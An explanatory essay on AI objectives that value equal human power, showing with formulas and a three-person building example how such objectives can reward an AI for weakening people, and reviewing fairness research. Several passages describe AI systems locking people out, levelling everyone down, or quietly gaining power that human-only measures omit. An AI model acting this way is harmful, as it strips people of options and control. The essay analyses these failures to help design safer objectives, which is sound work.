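# Levelling down and equal disempowerment under inequality-averse objectives for human power

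## How an aim of equal human power can leave everyone weak

Equal disempowerment is a state in which all humans have about the same power over what happens to them, and that power is low. It comes up in AI safety because some researchers want AI systems to aim directly at preserving and increasing human power, with extra weight on the people who have least. Such an aim combines how much power people have with how evenly they hold it. An AI system can make people more equal by strengthening the weak, but also by weakening the strong or weakening everybody.

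### Why human power might be the objective

A common plan for a helpful AI system is to have it learn what people want and then pursue that. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) objects that human preferences change, cannot be identified from behaviour alone, and are hard to predict with certainty. It proposes a system that tries to leave people able to get whatever they turn out to want, without guessing what that is. The system needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal and how the world responds, but no beliefs about which goal anyone actually has.

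This was tested in a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. A robot shares the grid with one human, who wants to reach a particular cell but is stuck behind a locked door. The robot is not told which cell that is and treats every open cell as a possible goal for the human. Its only reward comes from the human's power. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the doorway so the human could pass.

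The hope is that much safe behaviour follows from the same aim. A system whose objective rewards what people could attain has a reason to follow instructions, ask before doing something irreversible, and avoid shutting people out of decisions. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment is a very small proof of concept with only one human, so nobody else's power could suffer.

### Goals, effective options and bits

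Power here means the range of goals a person could attain. A goal is just a condition of the world that someone might want, such as being in a certain room at noon. In a later version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take each possible goal and ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they had it. The answer allows for the person's own mistakes, for what other people do and for what the AI system does, and it goes down somewhat if the goal takes a long time to reach. Call this number C. It is 1 for a goal the person attains at once and for sure, and 0 for a goal out of reach. Individual power is then

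log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²),

with one term for each possible goal. The sum inside the brackets is the person's number of effective options, and its base-2 logarithm is their individual power in bits. A free choice among 8 certain outcomes gives 8 effective options, or 3 bits.

The squares are there to reward reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 + 1 = 2 effective options, which is 1 bit. Now give that person a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes at stake. They can get any one of the four with probability one half at best, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 effective option, or 0 bits. That is the same score as for someone who faces a single fixed outcome and has no choice at all. Without the squares the coin tosses would have come out equal to the real choice. (The exponent could be any number above 1; Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural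 value.)

The word "effective" also matters for long menus. People pick the wrong item more often when there are very many, so each C falls as the menu grows, and past some length adding another item reduces the person's power.

Each additional bit doubles the number of options. Because the scale is logarithmic, the bits from independent choices add up. A choice among 8 meals is 3 bits and a separate choice among 4 films is 2 bits, so together they give 32 combinations, or 5 bits. The logarithm also compresses large differences. A person with 256 options has 64 times as many as a person with 4, but only four times as many bits.

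### Why designers add a preference for equality

Helping one person can hurt another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant only to increase the user's power, which they measured by how strongly a person's actions influence what happens later. The assistant's objective neither protected nor opposed the bystander's power. Yet in 27 to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less power than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving fewer for everyone else. The mechanism seems fairly general, but the people in these experiments were simulated and did not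 adapt to the assistant, so the percentages don't show how often this would happen in a real office.

The obvious repair is to include everybody's power in the objective, but this requires a rule for combining it, and addition is a bad one. Suppose an AI system controls the doors in a large building, and each room that a person can choose to go to counts as one goal. Ada can reach 256 rooms, Ben 16 and Cleo 4, so they have 8, 4 and 2 bits of power, or 14 bits together. The AI system then shuts Cleo in a single room and opens enough new rooms to Ada to give her 1,024. Cleo falls to 0 bits and Ada rises to 10, but the total is still 14, so an AI system that maximises total bits has no reason to avoid the change. If it adds up options instead of bits, it has a strong reason to make the change, since the total rises from 276 to 1,041.

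Many people worry about something like this on the scale of whole societies. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts with how uneven power already is. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But power still has many holders. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. The worry is that AI could change this. A post by the profile's author, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, describes how. Automation makes human labour less valuable, while a small group that owns a large AI workforce no longer needs many people's cooperation to get things done.

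Nobody knows how likely this is. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. nonplus says the figure rests on gut estimates, partly fed through a simple model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also voiced concern about such a concentration of power in August 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*.

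Heitzig and Potham do not want the robot to "concentrate power in the hands of a few", so they make its objective inequality-averse, meaning that it ranks a more equal distribution of power higher, other things equal. They adopt the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which a transfer of power from a stronger to a weaker person is an improvement if it does not reverse their order. They also make the aversion strong enough that, if two people each have at least two options, no gain to one can make up for leaving the other with no choice. In the building, this rules out the deal in which Cleo loses everything and Ada gains.

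### Three people in three states

Inequality aversion protects Cleo from Ada's gains, but that does not settle whether it also protects all three people from becoming equally weak. The AI system could set the doors in two other ways. Each person can reach 2 rooms in the levelled state and 10 in the middle state.

| State | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total power | Gap between strongest and weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
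| Unequal | 256 options (8 bits) | 16 options (4 bits) | 4 options (2 bits) | 14 bits | 6 bits |
| Middle | 10 options (3.32 bits) | 10 options (3.32 bits) | 10 options (3.32 bits) | 9.97 bits | 0 |
| Levelled | 2 options (1 bit) | 2 options (1 bit) | 2 options (1 bit) | 3 bits | 0 |

The gap in the last column is one measure of inequality. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For the options in the unequal state it is about 0.61. It is 0 in both the levelled state and the middle state, and it would also be 0 if all three people could reach 256 rooms. An AI system that only minimised this number would have no reason to choose one of these equal states over another. It might well take whichever was easiest to bring about, and locking doors is usually easier than building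 rooms.

Heitzig and Potham's formula combines the level of power and its distribution into a single number, rather than measuring equality alone. But a measure of equality alone shows what a concern for equality contributes on its own, and more complicated objectives can include a similar measure as one of their parts.

### Levelling down, costly redistribution and transfer to an AI system

People who object that an equality-seeking AI system would "drag everyone down" may mean any of several changes, and an argument against one often fails against another.

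The move from the unequal state to the levelled one is levelling down, meaning a change that lowers at least one person's power, raises nobody's, and makes the distribution more equal. Ada loses 7 bits, Ben 3 and Cleo 1. Cleo, whom the extra weight was supposed to help, ends up with half the options she had. A much milder case of levelling down would be for the AI system to close 240 rooms to Ada, leaving her with 16 like Ben, and change nothing for the others. The phrase is old. James Boswell recorded Samuel Johnson's remark in 1763 that levellers "wish to level down as far as themselves" (reproduced in the quotation collection WIST). Its use in philosophy owes most to Parfit. His *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture, named the "Levelling Down Objection" to the view that inequality is bad in itself, and credited Joseph Raz and Larry Temkin with suggesting such an objection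 earlier.

Moving from the unequal state to the middle one is different because Cleo gains. She goes from 4 options to 10, a gain of 1.32 bits, while Ada loses 4.68 bits and Ben loses 0.68. This redistributes power, but the strong lose much more than the weak gain. How much more depends on the unit. The losses are about four times the gain in bits but 42 times in options, since Ada and Ben together lose 252 options and Cleo gains 6. Someone could think the losses are too large in this case and still accept that a gain to the weak can justify a larger loss to the strong. Parfit opens with an example of Thomas Nagel's, in which a parent can move to a city where a child with a painful handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb where a healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Nagel thinks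 the handicapped child's need is still more urgent, though other considerations might outweigh it. Nobody could defend levelling down in this way, because it benefits no one.

The control that humans lose may pass to the AI system. The levelled state, in which each person has 2 options, could arise in two ways. The AI system might lock the other rooms so that nobody uses them, or it might keep all the rooms open and busy but decide who goes where, leaving each person one small choice between two rooms. The table would be the same in both cases because its columns cover only Ada, Ben and Cleo. They are the counted population, the set of individuals whose power enters the measure. The AI system is outside this population, so the measure omits its control over outcomes, which is called AI-held power. The system has this power whether or not it uses it or anyone intended it to have it.

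AI-held power can also grow while human power stays the same or even rises. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and reports everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, it may gain more power from the work than humans do, even without trying to. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem when human power also rises. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise treats AI systems gaining power and humans losing it as separate matters, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. In the building example, if the AI system adds a new wing that only it can enter, Ada, Ben and Cleo keep every room they had, at least until something they need moves into the new wing. When such a loss happens slowly, with people mattering less and less to how things run, it is called gradual disempowerment.

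Equal disempowerment is a state, and levelling down is only one way to reach it. If the AI system cuts everyone from 10 rooms to 2, all three people lose most of their options. They were equal before and remain equal, so a measure of inequality does not change, and this is not levelling down in the sense just given. The idea of equality also does not determine how few options count as disempowerment. Two each is surely low, but ten each is low by Ada's standards and a clear improvement by Cleo's.

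Several questions remain. Which ways of combining people's power would reward an AI system for moving Ada, Ben and Cleo to the levelled state, and which never would? What have learning systems done when researchers trained them to value equality? Can control pass to AI systems while the score for human power stays the same? If the levelled state is worse for everyone, is its equality good in any way, and is the answer the same for power as for well-being? Designers could try to prevent equal disempowerment by setting a floor under each person's power, rewarding the absolute level of power, or counting the power that AI systems hold. What would each of these measures prevent, and what drawbacks would it have?

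## Which formulas reward weakening people

A designer who wants both a high level of power and an even spread of it can take people's average power and subtract a penalty for inequality:

score = mean − λ × inequality.

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily inequality counts. At λ = 0, only the average matters. With a larger λ, the AI system will give up more average power for a more even distribution. Above some value of λ, the score goes up when the system takes power from Ada and gives nothing to anyone. That value depends on how the designer measures inequality.

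### Subtracting the variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the unequal state, Ada, Ben and Cleo have 8, 4 and 2 bits, so the mean is 4.67 bits and the variance is 6.22. In the levelled state, everybody has 1 bit, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. The levelled state scores higher when 1 > 4.67 − 6.22λ, which is true when λ is above about 0.59.

Cutting Ada's power alone raises the score at a much lower λ than that. Suppose one of n people, who has x bits, loses a small amount of power. For each bit lost, the mean falls by 1/n and the variance falls by 2(x − mean)/n. (Everybody else's distance from the mean shifts too, but those shifts cancel out.) The loss therefore raises the score when 2λ(x − mean) is more than 1, which means the person is more than 1/(2λ) bits above the mean. Ada is 3.33 bits above it, so cutting her power raises the score once λ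 passes 0.15.

With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 2 bits above the mean. An AI system that controls Ada's doors would bring her down from 8 bits to 6, or from 256 rooms to 64. It would stop there because the mean would have dropped to 4, leaving Ada exactly 2 bits above it. The score would rise from 3.11 to 3.33, even though nobody else had gained a room.

Cleo is below the mean, so the formula never rewards taking power from her alone. She loses power only when the same action also takes power from others, for instance if the AI system can either leave the building as it is or use a master switch that locks all but two rooms. A designer whose test compared only the unequal and levelled states would wrongly conclude that λ = 0.25 is safe, when at that value the AI system still locks three quarters of Ada's rooms.

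The same problem arises in finance. Portfolio theory often scores an investment by its mean payoff minus λ times its variance, and *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) shows that an investor who does this can prefer less money to more. In the paper's example, with four equally likely outcomes and λ = 1, an investment that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 scores 1.25, while one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 scores only 0.56. If the four outcomes stand for four people, the score is higher when the best-off person has 4 than when they have 5. The paper's condition for avoiding this is that no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), the same threshold as for Ada.

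They also construct a repaired score, the closest one that never falls when a payoff rises. It treats every payoff above a cap as if it were at the cap. In the building, with λ = 0.25, the cap is 6 bits. The score is then the same whether Ada has 6 bits or 8, so the AI system neither gains nor loses by locking her rooms.

Replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, doesn't help much in a large population. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) proves a general result about scores that combine a mean with a measure of spread. The result is about financial losses, but it also applies to power if the signs are reversed. A single positive λ can be safe for populations of every size only if the measure of spread never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance from the mean down to the weakest person. The standard deviation breaks this condition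 when a tiny minority is far ahead of everyone else. For n people, it is safe only up to λ = 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.71 for three people and 0.001 for a million. The variance has no safe positive λ even for three people, because someone can always be so far ahead that weakening them raises the score.

### Subtracting the Gini

One measure that does meet the condition is the absolute Gini, which is half the average gap in power between two people picked at random, allowing the same person twice. In the unequal state it is 1.33 bits. Dividing it by the mean gives the ordinary Gini index, here 0.29.

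If the strongest person loses one bit, the mean falls by 1/n. The gaps between that person and the n − 1 others each shrink by one bit, which lowers the absolute Gini by (n − 1)/n². The loss therefore raises the score when λ exceeds n/(n − 1). This threshold is 2 for two people, 1.5 for three, and barely more than 1 for a large population. The threshold is higher for the levelled state, which scores above the unequal state only when λ exceeds 2.75.

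Whether this formula rewards weakening someone depends on their rank, not on how far ahead they are, as it does with the variance. In a large population with λ = 2, it rewards weakening anyone in the top quarter, even if they are only slightly ahead of the person below. In the building, it rewards lowering Ada to Ben's 4 bits and no further for any λ between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, it rewards lowering both Ada and Ben to Cleo's 2 bits.

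The economist Amartya Sen proposed a well-known measure of this family, the mean multiplied by (1 − Gini index). This equals the mean minus the absolute Gini, so λ is 1. That is always below n/(n − 1), so weakening someone never raises the score. Sen's measure can also be written as a weighted average. For three people, the weights are 5/9 for the weakest, 3/9 for the middle person and 1/9 for the strongest. The unequal state scores (5 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 8)/9 = 3.33. Ada's weight is small but positive, so taking any power from her lowers the score.

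A small change to the formula removes that last bit of weight. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. One of its objectives was total income multiplied by a measure of equality, defined as 1 − n/(n − 1) × Gini index. The factor n/(n − 1) makes the equality measure run all the way from 0 to 1, but it also puts λ exactly at the threshold. If the richest agent earns one more coin, total income goes up, equality goes down, and the product stays the same, so the planner has no direct reason either to take that coin away or to leave it.

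Enflo's *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* (2022) discusses a measure of the same form for well-being. Two people with 1 unit each score 2, and the score is still 2 if one of them rises to 2 units. Enflo notes that this problem disappears with the plain Gini index instead.

It is also easy to set λ too high. Elsewhere in the paper, to make a different point, Enflo takes total well-being and subtracts the sum of the differences between every pair of people. Three people with 3, 2 and 1 units score 6 − 4 = 2. If the best-off person drops to 2 units, the score rises to 5 − 2 = 3. Adding up the differences without averaging them amounts to setting λ equal to n, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. With a thousand people, λ would be 1,000, and weakening anyone who is ahead of more than half the population would raise the score.

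### Adding up people who dislike inequality

Inequality penalties can also get into an objective indirectly, through the preferences of the people it serves. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for how people in economic experiments feel about unequal payoffs. For two people, where person i gets xᵢ and person j gets xⱼ, the utility of person i is

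Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first term is the person's own payoff, α measures how much they mind being behind, and β measures how much they mind being ahead. With more than two people, each person averages these comparisons over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is at most α. They also keep β below 1, because they find it very implausible that someone would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over another person, as a person with β = 1 would. They put no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer person lose $1.25.

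People do sometimes level down at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish player would accept any positive offer, but real players often refuse low ones, which leaves both players poorer but equal. In the formula, a player with α = 1 refuses any offer below a third of the sum.

Now suppose an AI system maximises the sum of two people's utilities, and both have the same α and β. If x₁ is the larger payoff, the sum is

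U₁ + U₂ = x₁ + x₂ − (α + β)(x₁ − x₂).

When the richer person loses one unit, the total payoff falls by 1 but the inequality penalty shrinks by α + β. The sum therefore rises whenever α + β is more than 1. This happens with α = 1 and β = 0.25, even though neither person would then give up any payoff to reduce their own lead. With these values, Ada's 8 bits and Cleo's 2 give a sum of 10 − 1.25 × 6 = 2.5, which rises to 4 if the AI system cuts Ada to 2 bits.

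Fehr and Schmidt's limit on β doesn't prevent this, because it concerns what one person would choose. The sum also includes the poorer person's dislike of being behind, which can be enough to make the total rise when the richer person's payoff falls. The threshold is the same for any number of people. With n people, the average utility is the mean payoff minus λ times the absolute Gini, where λ = (α + β) × n/(n − 1), so cutting the richest person's payoff raises the average once α + β exceeds 1. This is no objection to the formula as a description of how people behave, but it is an objection to telling an AI system to maximise the sum of such utilities. Researchers have also used the formula to train learning agents.

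### Relative and absolute measures

The Gini index is a relative measure, so it stays the same when everyone's amount changes by the same factor. If everyone's bits in the unequal state are halved, to 4, 2 and 1, the Gini index is still 0.29, while the absolute Gini falls by half and the variance falls to a quarter, from 6.22 to 1.56. The absolute Gini and the variance are absolute measures, which stay the same when everyone gains or loses the same amount. If each person in the unequal state loses one bit, neither changes, but the Gini index rises from 0.29 to 0.36 because the same gaps are larger relative to the mean.

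A relative measure used alone gives no protection against a general decline. In *TaxAI* (2023), a simulated economy for training AI systems that set taxes, one available reward is minus the Gini index of income times the Gini index of wealth. Halving everyone's income and wealth would leave this reward exactly as it was. (Because it is a product, perfectly equal incomes would also bring it to its maximum, however unequal wealth remained.)

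Subtracting the plain Gini index from mean power has a different drawback. The weaker the population is to begin with, the smaller the λ at which weakening its strongest member raises the score. In the unequal state, bringing Ada down to Ben's 4 bits raises the score once λ passes 8.75. If everybody had half as many bits, bringing her down to Ben's level would raise it once λ passed about 4.4.

Two other indices are based on the amount of power that, if everyone had it equally, would be as good as the actual distribution. Anthony Atkinson's index is relative. In one common version, the equal amount is the geometric mean, which for the unequal state is the cube root of 8 × 4 × 2, or 4 bits. The index is the fraction by which this falls short of the ordinary mean, about 0.14. Multiplying the ordinary mean by (1 − Atkinson index) gives the geometric mean again, which rises whenever anyone gains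 power, provided everyone has some. If Cleo has 0 bits, the geometric mean is 0 whatever Ada and Ben have, so the AI system could weaken both of them without lowering its score.

Serge-Christophe Kolm's index is the absolute counterpart. Subtracting it once from the mean gives Heitzig and Potham's exponential aggregate, up to a scale factor and a constant. This aggregate always rises when any person's power rises.

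The table applies several penalties to the building. For Atkinson, the penalty is the gap between the mean and the geometric mean.

| Penalty, multiplied by λ | Cutting Ada's power pays once λ exceeds | Levelled state beats unequal state once λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Absolute Gini | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Atkinson gap | 2 | 5.5 |
| Gini index | 8.75 | 12.83 |

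In every row, cutting Ada's power raises the score at a lower λ than the one at which the levelled state becomes preferred. The rows don't rank the formulas by safety, because the penalties are in different units and a λ of 1 means something different for each.

### Bits or options

All of these numbers would change if the designer measured power in options. Suppose the AI system divides everyone's options by four, leaving Ada with 64 rooms, Ben with 4 and Cleo with 1. Each person loses 2 bits, which leaves Cleo with no choice of room.

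| Measure of inequality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of bits | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Variance of bits | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Gini index of options | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Variance of options | 13,472 | 842 |

So inequality has gone up, stayed the same or fallen to a sixteenth of its earlier value, depending on the index and the unit. That choice also affects what the AI system would do. With a variance penalty on bits, the score drops by 2 whatever λ is, because the mean falls by 2 and the penalty doesn't change. With a variance penalty on options, the mean falls from 92 to 23, but once λ passes about 0.0055, the reduction in the penalty outweighs that loss. The AI system would then have a reason to take three quarters of everybody's options, including Cleo's.

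### Why a transfer rule is not enough

A fairness principle might exclude the formulas that reward weakening people. The usual candidate is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from stronger to weaker people. Heitzig and Potham apply it to transfers of bits.

The principle doesn't exclude levelling down, because it only compares states with the same total. It doesn't apply when Ada loses 2 bits and nobody gains any. The variance penalty satisfies the principle at every positive λ, including values at which the penalty rewards locking Ada's doors.

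The principle also depends on the unit. If one bit moves from Ada to Cleo, Ada goes from 256 rooms to 128 and Cleo from 4 to 8. This is an even exchange in bits, so it counts as an improvement under the principle. But Ada has lost 128 options and Cleo has gained only 4, so "transfer" is a misleading word for it, though it may still be a good trade because Cleo had so few.

A separate requirement, that the objective be strictly increasing, excludes levelling down. Under this requirement, the score rises whenever one person's power rises and nobody else's changes. Nobody gains from levelling down, so it can be broken into steps in which one person at a time loses power. Each step lowers the score, so the whole change does too. The requirement is a form of what economists call the Pareto condition. Heitzig and Potham impose it alongside Pigou–Dalton, and Sen's measure satisfies both.

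The word "strictly" matters because a score can fail to discourage levelling down even if it never rewards it. Suppose a designer tells the AI system to maximise only the weakest person's power. This score never rises when Ada loses power, but the AI system could cut both Ada and Ben to 4 rooms and the score would stay at Cleo's 2 bits. If the system had any reason to save electricity, and locking the rooms saved a little, that could be enough for it to lock them. Zheng and colleagues' objective and the capped score of Maccheroni and colleagues likewise fail to discourage weakening people at the top. The usual fix for the weakest-person rule is to break ties by comparing the power of the second weakest person, then the third, and so on.

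The test doesn't depend on whether power is measured in bits or options. More bits always means more options, so a score that strictly increases in one strictly increases in the other. The test also doesn't depend on the designer's reasons for caring about the weak. Philosophers distinguish egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from prioritarians, who think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that the reasons for a ranking are separate from its content, and that some egalitarians and prioritarians share a ranking. For example, Sen's measure looks egalitarian when written as the mean times (1 − Gini index), but looks like priority for the weak when written with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Enflo argues that any measure suitable for one view is suitable for the other. Some egalitarians reject the Pareto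 condition, but Enflo considers egalitarianism that accepts it much more popular. An AI system acts on the ranking, so once we know the formula, the philosophy behind it doesn't help us predict whether the system will lock Ada's doors.

A strictly increasing score can still favour changes that cause large losses for small gains. On Sen's measure, the unequal state scores 3.33 and the middle state, with 10 rooms each, scores 3.32, so the AI system would keep the unequal state by a narrow margin. If it could give everyone 11 rooms, the score would rise to 3.46 and it would make the change, even though Ada and Ben would lose 250 rooms between them and Cleo would gain only 7. How much redistribution of this kind to allow is a separate choice that the test does not settle.

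## What happened when learning systems were trained for equality

A formula shows which changes would raise a score, but whether a learning system finds them depends on what else it is optimising and on which changes are easy to make. Most of the evidence on this comes from classifiers, which researchers trained for equality between groups long before anyone suggested training systems to equalise human power.

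### Classifiers that became fairer by getting worse

A classifier sorts cases into categories, for example patients into high and low risk of cancer. Its recall is the share of real cases that it catches. If recall is 80% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, the classifier misses future cancers twice as often in Black patients. A designer can respond by demanding parity, which here means the same recall for both groups. A classifier can satisfy parity at any level of recall, whether it catches 95% of the cases in each group or none.

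Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why equalised recall tends to end up between the two groups' original rates. Designers usually look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity, and changing the least certain labels reduces accuracy least. Both groups have such labels. Moving borderline Black patients to "high risk" raises recall for Black patients, and moving borderline white patients to "low risk" lowers it for white patients. Each change reduces accuracy only slightly at first, then by more as the borderline cases run out. If, for illustration, the accuracy loss grows with the square of the shift, closing a 20-point gap by moving one group loses 20² = 400 units, while moving each group by 10 points loses only 10² + 10² = 200. Moving both groups therefore preserves more accuracy, even though lowering recall for white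 patients misses more of their cancers without catching any more in Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran standard example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on datasets about income and credit. The gap closed because the weaker group improved and the stronger group got worse. They call this levelling down, although in the strict sense the term applies only when no one gains. But if the gain didn't depend on the loss, as in the cancer example, the result combines two separate changes, one of which is pure loss. The usual way of reporting results hides such a loss because it gives the gap between the groups and not the performance of each.

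Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that existing fairness methods for image recognition often lowered accuracy for every group, and most for the groups that had been doing best. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they gradually increased the weight on a fairness penalty. The gap in recall between men and women shrank, but accuracy also fell for the group that started with the lowest accuracy.

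Their explanation is that large neural networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. If the network makes no errors on either group, the groups are already equal on the training data and the fairness penalty has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where it depends on how well the network generalises to each group, which most of the methods don't measure. These methods can still shrink the measured gap by making the network worse in general, for instance by adding noise to its training. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random has the same recall for every group. Zietlow and colleagues also tried generating extra training images for whichever group was doing worst, and this was the only method they tested that improved performance for the disadvantaged group.

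Hu and Chen (2020) proved in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that a stricter parity requirement can leave both groups worse off, which violates the Pareto condition. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) increased the weight on a fairness penalty in three classification tasks. In all three, the model moved well away from the Pareto frontier, the set of models where no group can do better unless another does worse. Some other model would therefore have been at least as good for every group and better for at least one, though this doesn't show that every group lost. The paper's method instead changes how much each group counts during training and stays on the frontier, so the waste seems to come from the penalty rather than from fairness as such.

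### Meta's housing ads

There is also evidence from a system in everyday use. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System measures how an ad's impressions (the times it appears on someone's screen) divide between groups, and compares this with the make-up of the ad's eligible audience. It then adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. If men are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the impressions, the "variance" (not the statistical measure) is 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires a variance below 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race.

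Like the Gini index, this measure is relative, and it counts impressions rather than people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which the measure scores as perfectly equal.

The researchers tested the system from outside by running the same ad twice, once with the housing-ad label that switches the system on and once without it. They ran 36 such pairs using six ads, with $20 and 24 hours for each ad and audiences balanced by race and gender. The system did what the settlement asks for. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. But with the system on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more.

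Six of the pairs used an ad for a hair product, which the researchers expected Meta's ordinary system to show mainly to Black women. In four of those six, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared, which is levelling down in the strict sense. The sample is small, though, and the two ads in a pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may also explain some of the difference. Still, the result is plausible, because a fixed budget reaches fewer people if each one costs more to reach. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost.

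A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows how a platform can level down without anyone intending it. When other advertisers competed much harder for women's attention than for men's, the platform's best way to satisfy parity was to show men fewer of the important ads and leave the number for women unchanged. Requiring total impressions of these ads to stay the same prevented this, because any that men lost then had to go to women.

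Sometimes no such repair exists. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on their cost of complying and the stakes attached to being classified as compliant. People with negative costs would comply even with nothing at stake. In one example, costs average 0 in group X, with a standard deviation of 2, and −1 in group Y, with a standard deviation of 1, so 50% of X and 84% of Y would comply without any stakes. If both groups must face the same stakes and have the same compliance rate, the only solution is a penalty of 2 for complying, which leaves only 16% of each group complying. In another of the paper's examples, the rates match at a reward of 2, which raises compliance in both groups, so the same fairness requirement can raise or lower compliance depending on the population.

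These cases involve real losses, such as a missed diagnosis or advertisement, but not losses of power, which covers many possible goals at once. Their structure still carries over. In most of them, equality was a separate requirement or penalty, and a different aim, such as accuracy or revenue, determined how the system met it. An AI system that has to keep people's power equal while also saving money would be in a similar position, and locking Ada's doors might well be its cheapest option. The evidence is much less relevant to strictly increasing objectives, because there the loss to Ada itself lowers the score. The image results raise a worry that applies more widely. The fairness penalty looked satisfied on the training data, and the harm only showed up on new data. An AI system that computes people's power inside its own model of the world could make a similar mistake.

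### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained such agents with a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The agents compared their recent rewards rather than their rewards at a single moment, because they rarely receive rewards at the same time.

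In one game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In another, the apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Selfish agents did badly in both. Agents that minded being ahead were better at keeping the river clean. Agents that minded being behind protected the apples by firing a beam that penalized over-pickers. The beam takes a little reward from the agent that fires it and a lot from the target, so firing it at a richer agent is levelling down in that moment. It helped later because the penalties discouraged over-picking.

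Inequality aversion made the group richer here, but both games were chosen because selfish play leaves everyone badly off, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The same formula can also favour a much worse outcome. If all agents get nothing, there is no inequality and each agent's reward is 0. If three agents instead have 8, 4 and 2 units, the last is behind the others by 4 units on average. Its reward is 2 − 4α, where α is the weight of the penalty for being behind. When α is above 0.5, this is negative, so the agent's reward is higher if everyone gets nothing.

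Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to avoid this by putting efficiency into the reward. Their method is called FEN, for Fair-Efficient Network. Leaving out a constant factor, each agent's reward is

average ÷ (ε + |own ÷ average − 1|),

where "own" is what the agent has earned per time step so far, "average" is the mean of this across all agents, and ε is a small positive number that stops the denominator from reaching zero. The reward goes up when the average rises and down when the agent is far from the average in either direction. As everyone's earnings approach zero together, so does the reward. If everyone has 10 units, the reward is ten times as high as when everyone has 1. In tests that included a job-scheduling problem, FEN agents learned to be both fair and efficient, and did better than the methods Jiang and Lu compared them with.

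The efficiency term prevents agents from scoring well when everyone has nothing, but they can still score well in other poor equal states. In the earlier example of agents with 8, 4 and 2 units, the average is 4.67. If ε is 0.1, the agent with 8 units scores 4.67 ÷ (0.1 + 0.71), or about 5.7. If all three had only 1 unit, each would score 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The richest agent's score would therefore rise even though it had lost seven eighths of its units, and the poorest agent's would rise from about 7 to 10 even though it had lost half. Only the middle agent would score lower, because it was already close to the average.

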